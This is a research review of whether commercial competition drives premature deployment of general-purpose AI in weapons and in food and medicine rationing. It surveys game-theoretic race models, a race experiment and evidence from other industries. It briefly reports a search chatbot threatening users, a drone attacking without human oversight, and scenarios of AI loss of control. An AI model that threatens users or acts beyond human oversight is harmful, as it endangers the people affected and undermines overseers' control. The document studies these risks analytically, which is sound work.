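# Commercial pressure and the fast deployment of general-purpose AI in weapons and in the allocation of food and medicine

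## The claim and the links that have to be checked

Companies that build large AI models sell them to consumers and offices, and also to armed forces, health insurers and public agencies. Critics of the latter sales claim that competition between the companies pushes powerful AI into weapons, and into the systems that decide who gets scarce food and medicine, before it is reliable enough for either use. Establishing this claim requires evidence that a system was deployed too early and that competition between sellers was the reason. An example of a bad system on a battlefield or in a hospital is not enough.

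Fielding a system means putting it into real use, as opposed to building or testing it. Commercial pressure is the gain a company expects from selling or fielding a system earlier than it otherwise would, or the loss it fears if a rival does so first. In a race dynamic, each competitor takes less care in order to keep up with the others, so all end up less safe than they would choose to be if they decided together.

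### What counts as general-purpose, autonomous and scarce

*International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) defines general-purpose AI as models and systems that can perform a variety of tasks instead of specialising in one function. The usual example is a large language model that can both summarise a contract and write computer code. The definition in the EU's AI Act, which the European Commission quotes in its guidance, is much the same. It requires "significant generality" and competence at a wide range of distinct tasks. Developers train a narrow model for one task, such as recognising vehicles in drone video.

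A language model that is trained a little further on military reports and sold as an intelligence assistant is still general-purpose AI under the definition in the first *International AI Safety Report* (2025), because adapting a model to a narrower set of tasks does not change its class. The same edition described lethal autonomous weapons as a use of narrow AI and left them out of its scope. But both editions count some models that steer robots, such as Google's PaLM-E, as general-purpose. The definition therefore allows for a weapon that contains a general-purpose model, and whether a given weapon does has to be checked.

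A narrow model needs its own development programme for each job, whereas a general-purpose model is mostly finished before anyone thinks of the job. A seller can take it into a new market with some further training, written instructions and connecting software, but its good results on old jobs are weak evidence of how well it will do the new one. If competition does shorten the time before a model is used, one would expect the largest reduction with general-purpose models. Harm from a narrow model is therefore evidence of how sellers and buyers behave, but only weak evidence about general-purpose AI.

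Decision support is software that proposes targets, denials or rankings for a person to approve, such as a program that lists suspected rocket launchers for an officer to review. An autonomous weapon, once activated, selects and attacks targets without further human action. *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (Hendrycks, Mazeika and Woodside, 2023) describes a likely early case from Libya in March 2020, in which a drone hunted retreating forces without human oversight. A weapon can have either autonomy or generality without the other. The Libyan case, for example, came more than two years before ChatGPT. Decision support can also move towards autonomy without any change to the software, if the officer approves everything on the list. Psychologists use the term "automation bias" for the tendency to accept a machine's suggestions without checking them enough.

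An allocation system is the set of rules, people and software that determine who receives a good when there is not enough for everyone, or when a payer limits what it will fund. A public agency runs one when it decides which households qualify for food benefits, as does an insurer when it decides whether to pay for another two weeks of nursing care. A supermarket that sells bread to anyone with the money does not. A household that the agency turns down by mistake did not choose the software and usually has nowhere else to apply, whereas a shopper who dislikes the bread can go to another shop.

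### Where the worry comes from

Hendrycks, Mazeika and Woodside, of the Center for AI Safety, describe two races, one of which is a military race between states. As AI speeds up combat, people can no longer follow it, and commanders hand over more decisions to keep up. In their example, a leader might believe that automating a weapon carries a 10 percent chance of a catastrophic loss of control, and that holding back carries a 99 percent chance of losing the war. A leader who sees the war as a fight for survival may accept the 10 percent risk. The opponent reasons the same way, and both sides end up facing a danger that neither wanted.

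In the corporate race, companies hurry to offer the first product instead of the safest, and a developer that follows rigorous safety procedures is slower and risks losing the market to one that does not. Hendrycks and colleagues cite Microsoft's launch of an AI-powered search engine in February 2023, when the company's chief executive, Satya Nadella, announced that "a race starts today". Within weeks, the search engine's chatbot had threatened users. Hendrycks and colleagues also cite older industrial disasters at Ford, Boeing and Union Carbide.

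These two accounts describe different pressures. In the military account the pressure comes from an enemy and companies barely figure, while in the corporate account it comes from a rival firm and the product is a search engine or a car. The claim about weapons therefore depends on whether rivalry between firms affects what an army buys and when. Hendrycks and colleagues state the worry well but do not test that link in their paper, which they wrote for a wide audience in a deliberately simplified style, with illustrative stories.

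Andrew Critch (2021) had already put the corporate version in a more general form in *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)*. Critch tells several variants of one story, all with the same ending. Competing technology companies sell software that can manage a business, and nearly all firms adopt it because those that don't fall behind. The automated firms begin to trade mainly with one another, faster than banks or regulators can follow, and the resulting "production web" eventually uses up the farmland, water and air that people need. In one variant managers lose their jobs first, and in another engineers do. In a third, the banks automate to keep up, and countries with strict rules either loosen them or decline.

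That sameness is Critch's point, and Critch calls it a robust agent-agnostic process, meaning one that tends to run its course whoever carries out each step. Critch's everyday example is a group walking to a restaurant. If one person is distracted, the rest keep walking and that person soon catches up. In the stories, the robust process is competitive pressure to produce. One can blame many actors together, none of them the main culprit, or the pressure itself. Critch regards both descriptions as true and thinks they lead to different remedies, the first aimed at the actors' preferences and the second at the terms on which they compete. Critch also concedes that competition does not always lower standards, and that policy research has found races to the top and to the middle.

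The alignment researcher Paul Christiano was not persuaded, and asked in the comments why any company would pursue production for its own sake if it, and the AI systems running it, served its shareholders. Christiano argued that a faithful firm would also automate, trade and grow, but would spend the proceeds on what its owners want, including breathable air. Christiano asked why the automated chief executive would not simply explain the situation to the board, and at which concrete decision a well-run firm goes wrong. Christiano thought that preserving human values amid such competition would require very little sacrifice. Critch answered that firms can be more or less faithful. In Critch's account, each board fears making decisions more slowly than its rivals, so it tells the automated executive to check in less often. Every board wishes the others would stop loosening their oversight,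 but they fail to reach an agreement.

The exchange ended without agreement on human extinction. Christiano's objection is much weaker against the smaller claim about weapons and rationing, because the people at risk are mostly not the owners. A family living near a misidentified target holds no shares in the company that supplied the software, and a patient whose care an insurer cuts short usually doesn't either. A firm could serve its shareholders perfectly and still deploy too early if other people bear the harm from its errors. But the demand for a concrete decision still applies, so anyone who says that competition caused an early deployment should be able to name the choice that competition changed.

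### What a panel of experts thought

Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026), in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, asked 272 experts from 37 countries about 24 AI risks, including "competitive dynamics". They used the Delphi method, in which experts answer anonymously, see the group's answers and reasons, and may then revise their own. 214 people completed all three rounds, which ran between September and November 2025. Experts rated severity only for risks on which they claimed expertise, and 68 claimed it for competitive dynamics. Each spread 100 percentage points over five levels of harm for the period to 2030. The top level, catastrophe, covered harms such as more than a million deaths or more than $100 billion in losses.

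| Competitive dynamics, 2025–2030 | Rating |
|---|---|
| Mean severity if current practice continues (scale of 1 to 5) | 3.49 |
| Chance of catastrophe if current practice continues | 16.6% (95% interval 12.0–21.6%) |
| Chance of catastrophe with pragmatic, cost-effective mitigation | 7% |

The severity score for competitive dynamics tied for highest with those for dangerous AI capabilities and for weapons and cyberattacks. The fall of about ten points under mitigation was among the largest for any risk. This suggests that the experts thought the risk tractable, though Saeri and colleagues caution that a risk with a high starting figure has more room to fall. One participant expected firms to release models they knew were likely to do harm, as car and chemical makers had done with their products. Another thought that developers could ease the race themselves by founding a jointly owned insurer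 that policed its members, but was less sure about rivalry between countries. When the whole panel picked its top three concerns, competitive dynamics was not among the five most common choices.

This shows that informed people take the danger seriously. But the figures are beliefs held by specialists in AI risk, some of whom volunteered, and Saeri and colleagues note that domain experts often give extreme outcomes higher odds than practised forecasters do. A larger problem is that the definition covers competition by "AI developers or state-like actors", so respondents who feared only an arms race between governments would have answered under the same item as those who feared only a sales race between companies.

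### Four links

Taken apart, the claim has four links, and each has to hold.

1. A seller gains from being early.
2. That gain changes what the seller offers or what the buyer accepts.
3. The system goes into use sooner, or with less testing, than it otherwise would have.
4. Harm follows.

The whole chain is less likely to hold than it seems, because all four links must be true. A person who is 80 percent sure of each link, given the ones before it, should be only about 41 percent sure of the whole chain (0.8⁴).

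Evidence that a seller gains from being early is the easiest to find. Contracts may set payment on delivery or make the first supplier hard to replace, and internal messages may show what managers feared. Hendrycks and colleagues quote a 2023 internal message in which a Microsoft executive called it an "absolutely fatal error" to worry just then about things the company could fix later. Terms that tie payment to performance in use would count against this link, as would a record of late entrants winning the business. It also matters which company the evidence concerns, because one firm often builds the model and another builds the product around it, and only one of them may be in a hurry.

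A commercial motive supports the claim only if it changed a decision. The best evidence is a dated document showing that a company dropped a ban on military use shortly after a rival won a defence contract, or that a buyer waived a requirement because another bidder would deliver without it. If the company made the same offer before it had any rival, or the buyer wrote the loose requirement before any seller appeared, the commercial gain was real but did not change the decision.

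The hardest thing to establish is whether the system went into use sooner than it otherwise would have, because nobody can observe the alternative. Researchers have to rely on comparisons, such as the planned test schedule against the one the agency followed, or a purchase with competing bidders against a similar one with a single possible supplier. If the buyer completed the test plan as written, on a date fixed before the bidding, that would be evidence against the link. Showing that the system went into use too soon, and not just sooner, also requires a measured error rate and a baseline, usually the error rate of the people or older software that did the job before. If a system wrongly rejects fewer hungry families than the caseworkers did, it may have been introduced too late. A good test score before release does not prove that a system is ready either, since Bengio and colleagues find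 that such tests often seem to overstate how useful a system is in practice.

To show that fast deployment caused harm, an investigator needs an identifiable error, a person harmed by it, and some reason to think that the skipped test or more time before deployment would have caught it. If wrongful denials were just as common under the old paper process, the software did not add to them. A better-tested model would also have changed little if staff knew the output was wrong and acted on it to meet a quota.

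### Why speed proves nothing about its cause

Armies and agencies have reasons to deploy AI quickly that have nothing to do with sellers. A country that loses soldiers every day in a war will field a half-tested drone, even if a state arsenal built it. A government that fears a rival state will order military AI even when only one company can supply it. An agency that has lost a third of its caseworkers may buy software to clear the backlog. And the software may be useful, in which case delay also causes deaths. War, state rivalry, tight budgets and usefulness would all lead to fast deployment, as commercial pressure would, so speed alone doesn't show which of them was the cause.

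The ease of replacing suppliers also doesn't show whether commercial pressure or customer demand drives deployment. If one company withdraws and another delivers much the same system a few months later, the cause could be competition among suppliers, as with Critch's walkers closing ranks, or equally a determined customer who would have found a supplier anywhere.

To separate the explanations, researchers need cases where one factor changes and the others stay the same. Two purchases by the same army in the same year, one with five bidders and one with a sole supplier, are better evidence of the effect of commercial pressure than any number of rapid deployments. So is a launch date that moved after a competitor's announcement, when nothing had changed at the front or in the budget. The explanations can also be true together. A war may create the demand while rivalry between sellers determines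 how much testing the army gets. Researchers would then need to estimate how many months or tests were skipped compared with the same war without competing sellers. Where that difference is small, a rule that slows the companies will do little, and the buyer makes the decision that matters.

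## What models and experiments on races predict

Game theorists have built mathematical models of races in which each competitor decides how careful to be based on what it expects its rivals to do. The assumptions in these models are explicit, so a reader can check whether they hold for a given sale. The models also predict when rivalry should matter a lot and when it should hardly matter. They cannot establish that a particular company sold a system too early.

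### How a leader ends up cutting corners

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) sets out a simple model that much later work cites. Several teams compete to build the first very powerful AI. Each team has a fixed capability and chooses a level of safety between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (every precaution). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is its capability minus its safety level. The team with the highest score finishes first. The winner's AI works as intended with a probability equal to the winner's safety level, and otherwise causes a disaster. A winner with a safety level of 0.7 therefore has a 30 percent chance of causing a disaster.

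Every team values its own success at 1 and a disaster at 0, no matter which team causes the disaster. A rival's success is worth 1 minus the team's "enmity", which measures how much the team minds a rival winning. A team with an enmity of 0 does not care who wins, while a team with an enmity of 1 considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

If all the teams know each other's capabilities, the strongest team can take more precautions than the second team and still win. But if it takes too many, the second team could overtake it by cutting its own precautions. Let *s* be the leader's safety, *d* its lead in capability and *e* the enmity.

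1. To overtake, the second team has to bring its safety just below *s − d*. Its AI would then succeed with a probability of about *s − d*, which is also what winning is worth to it.
2. If it stays behind, the leader succeeds with probability *s*, and the second team gets 1 − *e* when that happens. Staying behind is therefore worth *s*(1 − *e*).
3. Overtaking pays if *s − d* is greater than *s*(1 − *e*), which simplifies to *s* > *d/e*.

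The leader wants to be as safe as it can without losing, so it stops at that boundary:

leader's safety = min(1, lead ÷ enmity)

Armstrong and colleagues give this formula in their paper and briefly explain that, at that level, the second team's gain from winning does not make up for the extra risk.

With a lead of 0.2 and an enmity of 0.5, the leader's safety is 0.4 and the chance of disaster is 60 percent. At that level of safety, overtaking and staying behind are each worth 0.2 to the second team, so it is indifferent between them. Raising the enmity to 1 with the same lead lowers safety to 0.2 and raises the chance of disaster to 80 percent. The leader wins in both cases, and nobody wants a disaster. The leader cuts its precautions only because the second team would otherwise cut its own and win.

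The risk of disaster here depends more on the gap between the top two teams than on how good either of them is, and the gap tends to shrink as more teams enter. If capabilities are spread evenly between 0 and 1 and enmity is 1, the formulas give an average disaster risk of 67 percent with two teams and 83 percent with five.

The danger is greater when teams know one another's capabilities. When no team knows anyone's capability, including its own, the risks are 50 and 80 percent. A team that trims its safety slightly then gains the same small chance of winning whether it is strong or weak. Balancing that gain against the extra risk gives a safety level of *µ/(en)*, where *n* is the number of teams and *µ* is the range of capabilities. When *µ* is large, skill decides the race and skimping on precautions gains little, so teams can be more careful. Extra teams increase the danger except when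 each team knows only its own capability and skill matters a lot. In that case they reduce it, because only weak teams take risks and a weak team is unlikely to beat many rivals.

Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026), in *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, also find that more firms mean more danger, but for different reasons. In their model, firms divide scarce resources between speed and safety while racing to artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches or exceeds people at a wide range of mental tasks. If more firms share the same total resources, more of the total goes to speed. Above a critical number of firms, they keep racing even though each expects to be worse off if AGI is built. Dziuda explains why in an article from the public policy school UChicago Harris (2026). A firm that drops out still suffers if a rival causes a catastrophe, so it may as well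 stay in and hope to win.

The same cutoff determines whether giving each firm more resources raises or lowers the risk. AGI comes sooner either way. When there are few firms, according to UChicago Harris, extra resources can make AI safer because the firms spend part of them on safety. A limit on computing power could then make AI less safe.

### When danger slows the firms down

Teams in the 2013 model choose their level of safety only once, but real companies can watch each other and change course, which gives them a chance to hold back together. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two firms that can speed up or slow down at any moment while safety research advances at a fixed, slower pace. Once the leading firm's AI becomes too capable for safety research to handle, a disaster may strike that would permanently end both firms' profits.

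Whether that shared threat restrains the firms depends on the hazard, roughly the rate at which disasters arrive during an all-out race. Let *g* be the speed of safety research as a fraction of the firms' top speed, *α* the rate at which a firm's profit grows with its own capability, and *β* the rate at which its profit shrinks as its rival advances.

- If the hazard is below (1 − *g*)(*α* − *β*), the firms race.
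- If it is between that value and (1 − *g*)*α*, racing and keeping to the safe pace are both stable, and the outcome depends on what each firm expects of the other.
- If it is above (1 − *g*)*α*, racing at every stage is no longer stable, and keeping to the safe pace is.

Fudenberg and Koh work through a case with *g* = 0.5, *α* = 2 and *β* = 1, which puts the two boundaries at 0.5 and 1. At a hazard of 0.9, two evenly matched firms each earn 0.40 times their starting profit if both keep to the safe pace, and about 0.34 times if both race. But a firm with a small lead earns 0.3396 if it slows down while its rival keeps racing, and 0.3448 if it keeps racing too. This small loss is enough to stop either firm from slowing down first.

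The safe pace also depends on how quickly firms can see each other's progress. A firm that can hide its progress until it releases a product can build up a lead before its rival notices, so in the middle range the safe pace survives only if this delay is short. Information is dangerous in the 2013 model because teams choose once and use what they know to work out how much safety they can give up. In a continuing race, firms can instead use it to respond to a rival that abandons the safe pace.

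*Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026), an earlier paper by the same economists, presents a model that helps separate the effect of a rival from the ordinary wish for profit. Each firm develops its technology until it decides to stop for good, and development becomes more dangerous as it goes on. A firm stops when the percentage gain in profit from going further no longer exceeds the hazard. With one set of values from the paper, the formulas give a stopping point of about 1.9 units of technology for a firm whose only rival never got started, and about 3.5 for two evenly matched firms. So a firm without an active rival still takes risks, and rivalry accounts only for the increase from 1.9 to 3.5.

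### Three racing labs and a common rule

Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, estimates how much rivalry speeds up AI development. The model covers a "takeoff period", which begins with AI that can automate the engineering of machine learning and ends with AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. Each of three labs decides what share of its computing power to put into research on more capable AI. A lab that arrives earlier has a better chance of winning a commercial prize, but a catastrophe at any lab wipes out all three. In the model, the period lasts 18 months when the labs race and 69 months when a common rule sets the same research share for all of them, chosen to maximise their joint payoff.

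The first number is an input that Gan takes from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. The number of labs and the chance of catastrophe in a race come from the same scenario.

| Quantity | Value | Origin |
|---|---|---|
| Length of the period when labs race | 18 months | Assumed |
| Chance of catastrophe when labs race | 75% | Assumed |
| Computing power that racing labs put into research | 50% | Assumed |
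| Prize as a share of what the labs stand to gain | 50% | Assumed |
| Effect of a one-year head start on the odds of the prize | 2.5 times | Fitted so that labs choose 50% |
| Computing power for research under a common rule | 0.06% | Calculated |
| Length of the period under a common rule | 69 months | Calculated |
| Chance of catastrophe under a common rule | 6% | Calculated |

Gan therefore assumes, rather than predicts, that labs race at this speed, and works out how strong the contest for the prize would have to be to make them choose it. A lab that joins a common rule accepts another month of delay if the delay cuts the cumulative hazard by at least 0.25 percent, which is just enough to make up for getting its money later. A racing lab requires a cut of at least 8.3 percent. Of the difference, 0.5 percentage points arise because each lab counts only a third of the danger it creates,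 and 7.5 points come from the contest. But the 7.5 is the remainder after Gan fixed everything else, so it is only as reliable as the assumed 50 percent.

The share of risk attributed to the contest also depends on the method. If Gan removes the contest first and the shared danger second, the contest explains 91 percent of the gap in catastrophe risk between racing and the common rule. In the opposite order it explains 39 percent, and the average of the two is 65 percent. If the chance of catastrophe in a race is 25 percent instead of 75, the average falls to 44 percent. If the full-speed period is shorter than about 13 months, labs do not choose the assumed research share at any strength of contest. The 69-month figure is best read as an illustration of how large the effect of competition could be, under inputs that nobody has measured.

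The model is more useful on what happens when one company holds back alone. If one lab cuts its research to the level of the common rule, the other two reduce theirs only from 50 to 35 percent of their computing power. The chance of catastrophe falls from 75 to 57 percent. That drop is 27 percent of what the same limit would achieve if it bound every lab. Bueno de Mesquita and Dziuda are more hopeful and expect rivals to slow down when a firm credibly commits to caution. In Gan's model, small steps towards caution by one lab make rivals slow down only if the prize is large compared with what every lab keeps anyway, and otherwise make them speed up.

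Safety spending also has the side effect of speeding up research. When Gan raises every lab's safety share from 5 to 25 percent of computing power, the labs raise research from 50 to 75 percent. The risk still falls, to 54 percent, but the faster research offsets part of the benefit. Gan therefore expects the White House accord of September 2026, which asks companies for safety audits but does not limit their pace, to leave the race about as fast as before.

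### An experiment with paired players

All of these results come from mathematical models that assume firms calculate perfectly. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, Fernández Domingos and Han (2026) had people compete in a simulated race for money. They recruited participants online and paired them, with each player acting as a company developing a technology. The main analysis covers 338 people and 2,888 decisions.

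In each round, both players chose between safe and unsafe development at the same time. A safe choice moved a player forward one step, and an unsafe choice one and a half. Unsafe choices also earned more immediately. A player who chose unsafe development against a safe rival earned 2.4 units, while the rival earned 0.6. Two safe players earned 1 unit each, and two unsafe players earned 2 each. The race lasted at least five rounds, and after that each round had a 20 percent chance of being the last. The player who had gone furthest won 100 units, worth £2, and tied players split the prize.

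Only the winner risked a "setback", which meant losing everything earned in the game. Its probability was the winner's share of unsafe choices multiplied by 10, 60 or 90 percent, depending on the group. A winner in the 60 percent group who made unsafe choices half the time had a 30 percent chance of losing everything. Each player could see the rival's last move, progress and accumulated risk.

Fernández Domingos and Han registered two predictions before collecting data. They expected people to play safe more often when the maximum risk was 90 percent than when it was 60 percent. They also expected a player's general taste for risk, measured with a choice between gambles, to predict unsafe play. Neither prediction held. They added the 10 percent group after the first results had departed from their model. The last two columns of the table below follow from the payoff rules for a game of nine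 rounds, the expected length.

| Maximum risk | Unsafe choices from round 2 on | Expected earnings if both always play unsafe | Expected earnings if both always play safe |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 64% | 61 | 59 |
| 60% | 56% | 27 | 59 |
| 90% | 56% | 7 | 59 |

When the maximum risk was 90 percent, people still chose unsafe more than half the time, even though two players who always did so could expect to earn about an eighth of what two safe players would. The payoff rules may explain this. Against a rival who always plays safe, a single unsafe move in nine rounds is enough to win the whole prize. That move carries a 10 percent risk of a setback and raises expected earnings from 59 to about 99. As in the 2013 model, a small cut in safety can bring a large reward if it is just enough to get ahead.

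The higher rate of unsafe play in the 10 percent group is weaker evidence than it looks. The difference from the other two groups appears in simple comparisons but is not significant in regressions that control for nationality and other traits. Sixty-nine percent of players in the 10 percent group were South African, compared with 23 percent in the 60 percent group, and the researchers collected the groups' data months apart.

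After both predictions failed, Fernández Domingos and Han looked for other patterns. The clearest was that players tended to copy their rival. For a player who had just played safe, the odds of an unsafe choice were nearly twice as high if the rival had played unsafe in the previous round. The evidence is strong in their main regressions (p = 0.001 and 0.002 in the two fullest versions), but only borderline in the type of analysis they had preregistered (p = 0.057). It also doesn't prove that one move caused the next, because both players had been reacting to each other from the start.

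The evidence for the finding in the paper's title is weaker. When both players had just played safe, players who were behind chose unsafe more often, but the effect is significant in only one of the two fullest regressions (p = 0.048, against 0.113 in the other). When a player's own last move was unsafe, players who were ahead were estimated to be somewhat more likely to choose unsafe again. A fear of falling behind may well exist, but this experiment is modest evidence for it.

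Fernández Domingos and Han also simulated a population of players who copy successful strategies. When players copy success closely, the strategy that prevails depends on the maximum risk. At 10 percent, players always choose unsafe. At 60 percent, they start unsafe and then copy their rival, and at 90 percent, they start safe and then copy their rival. The simulation fits the experiment best when players barely respond to earnings and often switch strategies at random, so the theory leaves much of what people did unexplained.

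A larger limitation for studying commercial pressure is that every participant had a rival and played for the same prize. Without a group that played alone or for a smaller prize, the experiment cannot show how much of the unsafe play came from competition. Players also bore the risk themselves, whereas a bad weapon or a wrong denial of care mostly harms somebody else.

### From building AI to selling it

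The models describe companies that want to be first to build a powerful AI, not companies that sell an existing AI system to an army or a health insurer. None of the models includes a customer who compares products. In Gan's model, the labs gain nothing from serving customers, so its figures of 18 and 69 months cannot be applied to sales. The mechanism can still apply, but only if three assumptions hold.

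**Being first has to bring a large prize.** In the race to AGI, the prize is leadership of an industry. In a sale, it is the contract and any business that follows, which may last for years if the supplier becomes hard to replace but amount to much less if the buyer reopens the order every year. In Gan's model, when a head start counts half as much, the racing labs cut research from 50 to 8 percent of computing power, and the chance of catastrophe drops from 75 to 49 percent.

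**Taking care has to delay delivery.** This is quite plausible for a general-purpose model, since testing it on the new job may be much of the work that remains when the buyer appears. But if the buyer needs a year to approve the budget and connect its databases, the seller can test during that year, and a rival that skips the test will not deliver any sooner.

**The harm has to fall on others.** In the AGI models, part of the harm falls on others because a catastrophe ruins every firm and each firm ignores the damage to its rivals. With targeting or rationing software, nearly all of the harm falls on others. That gives a seller even less reason to be careful, but it also weakens the case that competition is to blame. In *Racing to Ruin*, a lone firm stops when the danger to its own profits outweighs the gain. A firm whose profits are never in danger doesn't stop, with or without a rival.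 A law that shields a supplier from lawsuits can therefore explain hasty deployment equally well whether the supplier is a monopolist or one of five competing bidders.

One of the more alarming results about AGI races doesn't carry over here. In those races, firms keep going at an expected loss because dropping out wouldn't protect them from a catastrophe. A company that declines to sell rationing software isn't harmed when a competitor's product fails, and may even gain from the competitor's embarrassment. It can therefore stay out if it expects to lose money or reputation on the deal.

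### Buyers who can judge quality

The most important thing missing from the models is a buyer who can tell a reliable product from an unreliable one. The model by Armstrong and colleagues needs only one more term to include such a buyer. Suppose that each unit of safety still costs a seller one unit of score through lost time, but earns back *v* units because the buyer notices it and wants it. A rival now gains less from each cut in safety, and the same steps as before give:

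leader's safety = min(1, lead ÷ (enmity × (1 − *v*)))

With a lead of 0.2 and an enmity of 1, the leader's safety was 0.2 without a buyer. Safety doubles to 0.4 when *v* is 0.5 and reaches 1 when *v* is 0.8. At that point the leader takes every precaution, even though precautions still slow it down. When *v* is above 1, the formula no longer applies, because the safer product has the advantage and sellers compete by becoming safer. The extension is only a sketch, but it shows that the same rivalry can lower or raise safety depending on what the buyer can see.

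Buyers find it harder to judge the quality of general-purpose AI than that of most goods, because its record on other jobs is a poor guide to how it will do on theirs. The value of *v* is close to zero for a buyer who has seen only a polished demonstration, but a buyer with its own test data and enough time to use them can raise it considerably.

The buyer must also want the kind of quality that protects the people at risk. An army has a stronger interest in a drone that hits the enemy than in one that recognises a civilian. An insurer may measure precisely how much money a system saves but care less about how many patients it wrongly turns down. Sellers would then compete to save the insurer money, and patients could end up worse off than if nobody could measure the systems' performance. Liability can partly correct this, because a buyer or seller that has to pay for wrongful denials will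 start to count them.

Unlike any company in the AGI race, a large buyer can also require every bidder to pass the same test before delivery, which is a common rule in the sense of Gan's model. The bidders don't have to trust each other or agree on anything, and none loses the contract by being careful. If an army or agency could have set such a test and chose not to, its decision explains at least part of the haste.

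The models suggest that, in a particular purchase, bidders of nearly equal ability would cut more testing than a bidder that is far ahead, because a clear leader can take longer and still win. Cuts would come soon after a visible move by a rival. They would be smaller where the buyer runs its own trials, and smaller again where a late entrant can still win the business. A sole supplier would test more than competing bidders if it faced the same deadline and liability rules.

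## What competition has done to safety in other industries and in AI companies

Economists have measured how increased competition affects safety and quality outside AI, with mixed results. Competition made car inspections more lenient and lowered the quality of some scientific work, but fewer patients died in English hospitals where the hospitals had to compete.

### Garages that let cars through

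Most American states that test vehicle emissions have private firms do it, and in New York motorists can choose their garage. Bennett and colleagues (2013), in *Customer-Driven Misconduct*, analysed 28 million tests from more than 11,000 facilities and found that garages with more competitors passed a higher share of cars. These garages were also more likely to lose the customers whose cars they failed. Newly opened garages were more lenient too. In New York State alone, this leniency may have let through 39,000 cars that should have failed.

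That number is small compared with 28 million tests, but passing those cars was illegal, so the pressure was enough to make some firms break the law. Nobody assigned garages to neighbourhoods at random, so part of the difference could come from the cars and drivers in places with many garages. The finding about lost customers makes competition the more plausible explanation, because it shows what a lenient garage stood to gain. Bennett and colleagues also cite economic theory in which a monopoly can be less corrupt than two competing firms when customers want the rules bent.

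### Scientists in a hurry

Structural biologists determine the three-dimensional structures of proteins and deposit them in a public archive, the Protein Data Bank. The first team to publish a structure gets most of the credit. Clancy explains in the newsletter *What's New Under the Sun* that the archive is unusually good for studying these races because it holds standard measures of quality, such as how well a structure fits the underlying data. Scientists also report when they took their samples to a synchrotron, a powerful X-ray source, so researchers can see which teams were working on the same protein.

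*Race to the Bottom* (Hill and Stein, 2025) compared protein structures by how promising they looked in advance. The more promising ones attracted more competition, and teams finished them faster and at lower quality. Promising proteins might simply be harder to work on, so Hill and Stein looked separately at scientists whose jobs make them care less about publishing first. The pattern was weaker for these scientists, which difficulty alone would not explain. Of all the studies here, this one comes closest to comparing the same work with and without a race. Hill and Stein estimate that bringing the low-quality structures up to standard would cost between $1.5 billion and $8.8 billion, counting from the archive's founding in 1971, but that range is too wide to be more than a rough guide.

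This happened even though the prize was not winner-take-all. In *Scooped! Estimating Rewards for Priority in Science* (2025), Hill and Stein found that teams beaten to publication still got a good deal of attention for their work, though less than they would have if they had published first.

### Drugs approved just before a deadline

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) gets part of its budget from drug makers' fees, and in return it must decide on applications by fixed deadlines. In 1997 Congress shortened the standard review to 10 months and kept a 6-month deadline for priority drugs. Harvard Magazine's *Prescription for Error?* (2008) describes how Daniel Carpenter, Jerry Avorn and Evan James Zucker looked for effects of such deadlines in the approval times of all new drugs the FDA reviewed between 1950 and 2004.

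According to the trade magazine MM+M, the FDA had since 1993 approved 97 drugs in the last two months before a deadline, and 14 percent of them later showed serious safety problems, compared with 3 percent of 216 other drugs approved in the same years. That is about 14 drugs in the first group and six or seven in the second, so reclassifying a handful would change the ratio considerably. FDA staff disputed the data soon after Carpenter and coauthors published the study, and the researchers defended their finding. Difficult applications may also take the longest and therefore pile up at the deadline, in which case some of those drugs would have been riskier whenever the FDA approved them.

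The FDA has no competitor, so this is evidence that a shortage of time can do harm, but not that competition causes the shortage. Commercial pressure may still have played a part, since critics warned at the time that the fees made the FDA too dependent on the companies it regulates. In an AI purchase, it therefore helps to know who set the delivery date, because a deadline set by an agency or a legislature can cut testing time as much as a rival's launch can.

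### Hospitals with fixed prices

Before 2006, local public agencies in England bargained with hospitals over price and volume, and doctors referred patients to whatever was available. According to the NBER's *Hospital Competition and Patient Outcomes*, the National Health Service then began to pay hospitals fixed, regulated prices and required that every patient get a choice of five hospitals. Hospitals could then compete for patients on quality but not on price.

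*Death by Market Power* (Gaynor, Moreno-Serra and Propper, 2010) used records from 162 hospitals with about 11 million discharges a year in total. The reform applied everywhere but could make little difference to a hospital with no others nearby, so Gaynor and colleagues compared hospitals where competition was feasible with hospitals where it was less feasible. Patients in the more competitive markets were less likely to die and had shorter stays, at the same cost.

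Other researchers have questioned how the effect could work, because much of the research on this reform measures deaths after heart attacks, and patients in an ambulance do not compare hospitals. Defenders answer that heart-attack deaths are a sign of how well a hospital is run overall. Prices also seem to matter. English hospitals competed partly on price in the 1990s, and Propper and other economists who studied that market found higher death rates from heart attacks where competition was stronger.

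### What the customer wants

| Case | How sellers or teams got ahead | Who could judge quality | Who bore most of the harm | With more competition |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Emissions tests | Passing the car | The motorist saw only pass or fail | The public | More lenient tests |
| Protein structures | Publishing first | Specialists, from standard measures | Later users of the structures | Faster, poorer work |
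| English hospitals after 2006 | Attracting patients at a fixed price | Patients and their doctors, in part | Patients | Fewer deaths |

Fixing prices is not enough to protect people. Bennett and colleagues argue that competition is especially likely to encourage illegal favours where firms cannot compete on price, and the English reform also removed price competition. In both cases, firms competed on whatever else customers valued, which was survival for patients but only the certificate for many motorists. Insurers and armies that buy AI may be more like the motorists, since many of the people harmed by its errors have no say in the purchase.

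Measuring quality is not enough to protect it when the reward goes to whoever finishes first. Anyone could look up how good a protein structure was, but racing teams still deposited worse ones because the first team got the credit. By the same logic, an agency that publishes an AI system's error rate but awards the contract to the earliest bidder should expect bidders to give up accuracy for speed.

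### Less time to test

OpenAI spent six months on safety tests of its GPT-4 model before releasing it in 2023. In April 2025 the *Financial Times* reported that testers had only days to evaluate a newer model, o3. The Decoder's *Security testing under pressure as OpenAI accelerates AI development* summarises the report, in which people involved said the tests were less thorough and had too few resources, and that OpenAI wanted to keep pace with Meta, Google and xAI. One tester, quoted in City AM's *OpenAI cuts safety tests in 'reckless' AI push*, thought the company should be getting more cautious rather than less.

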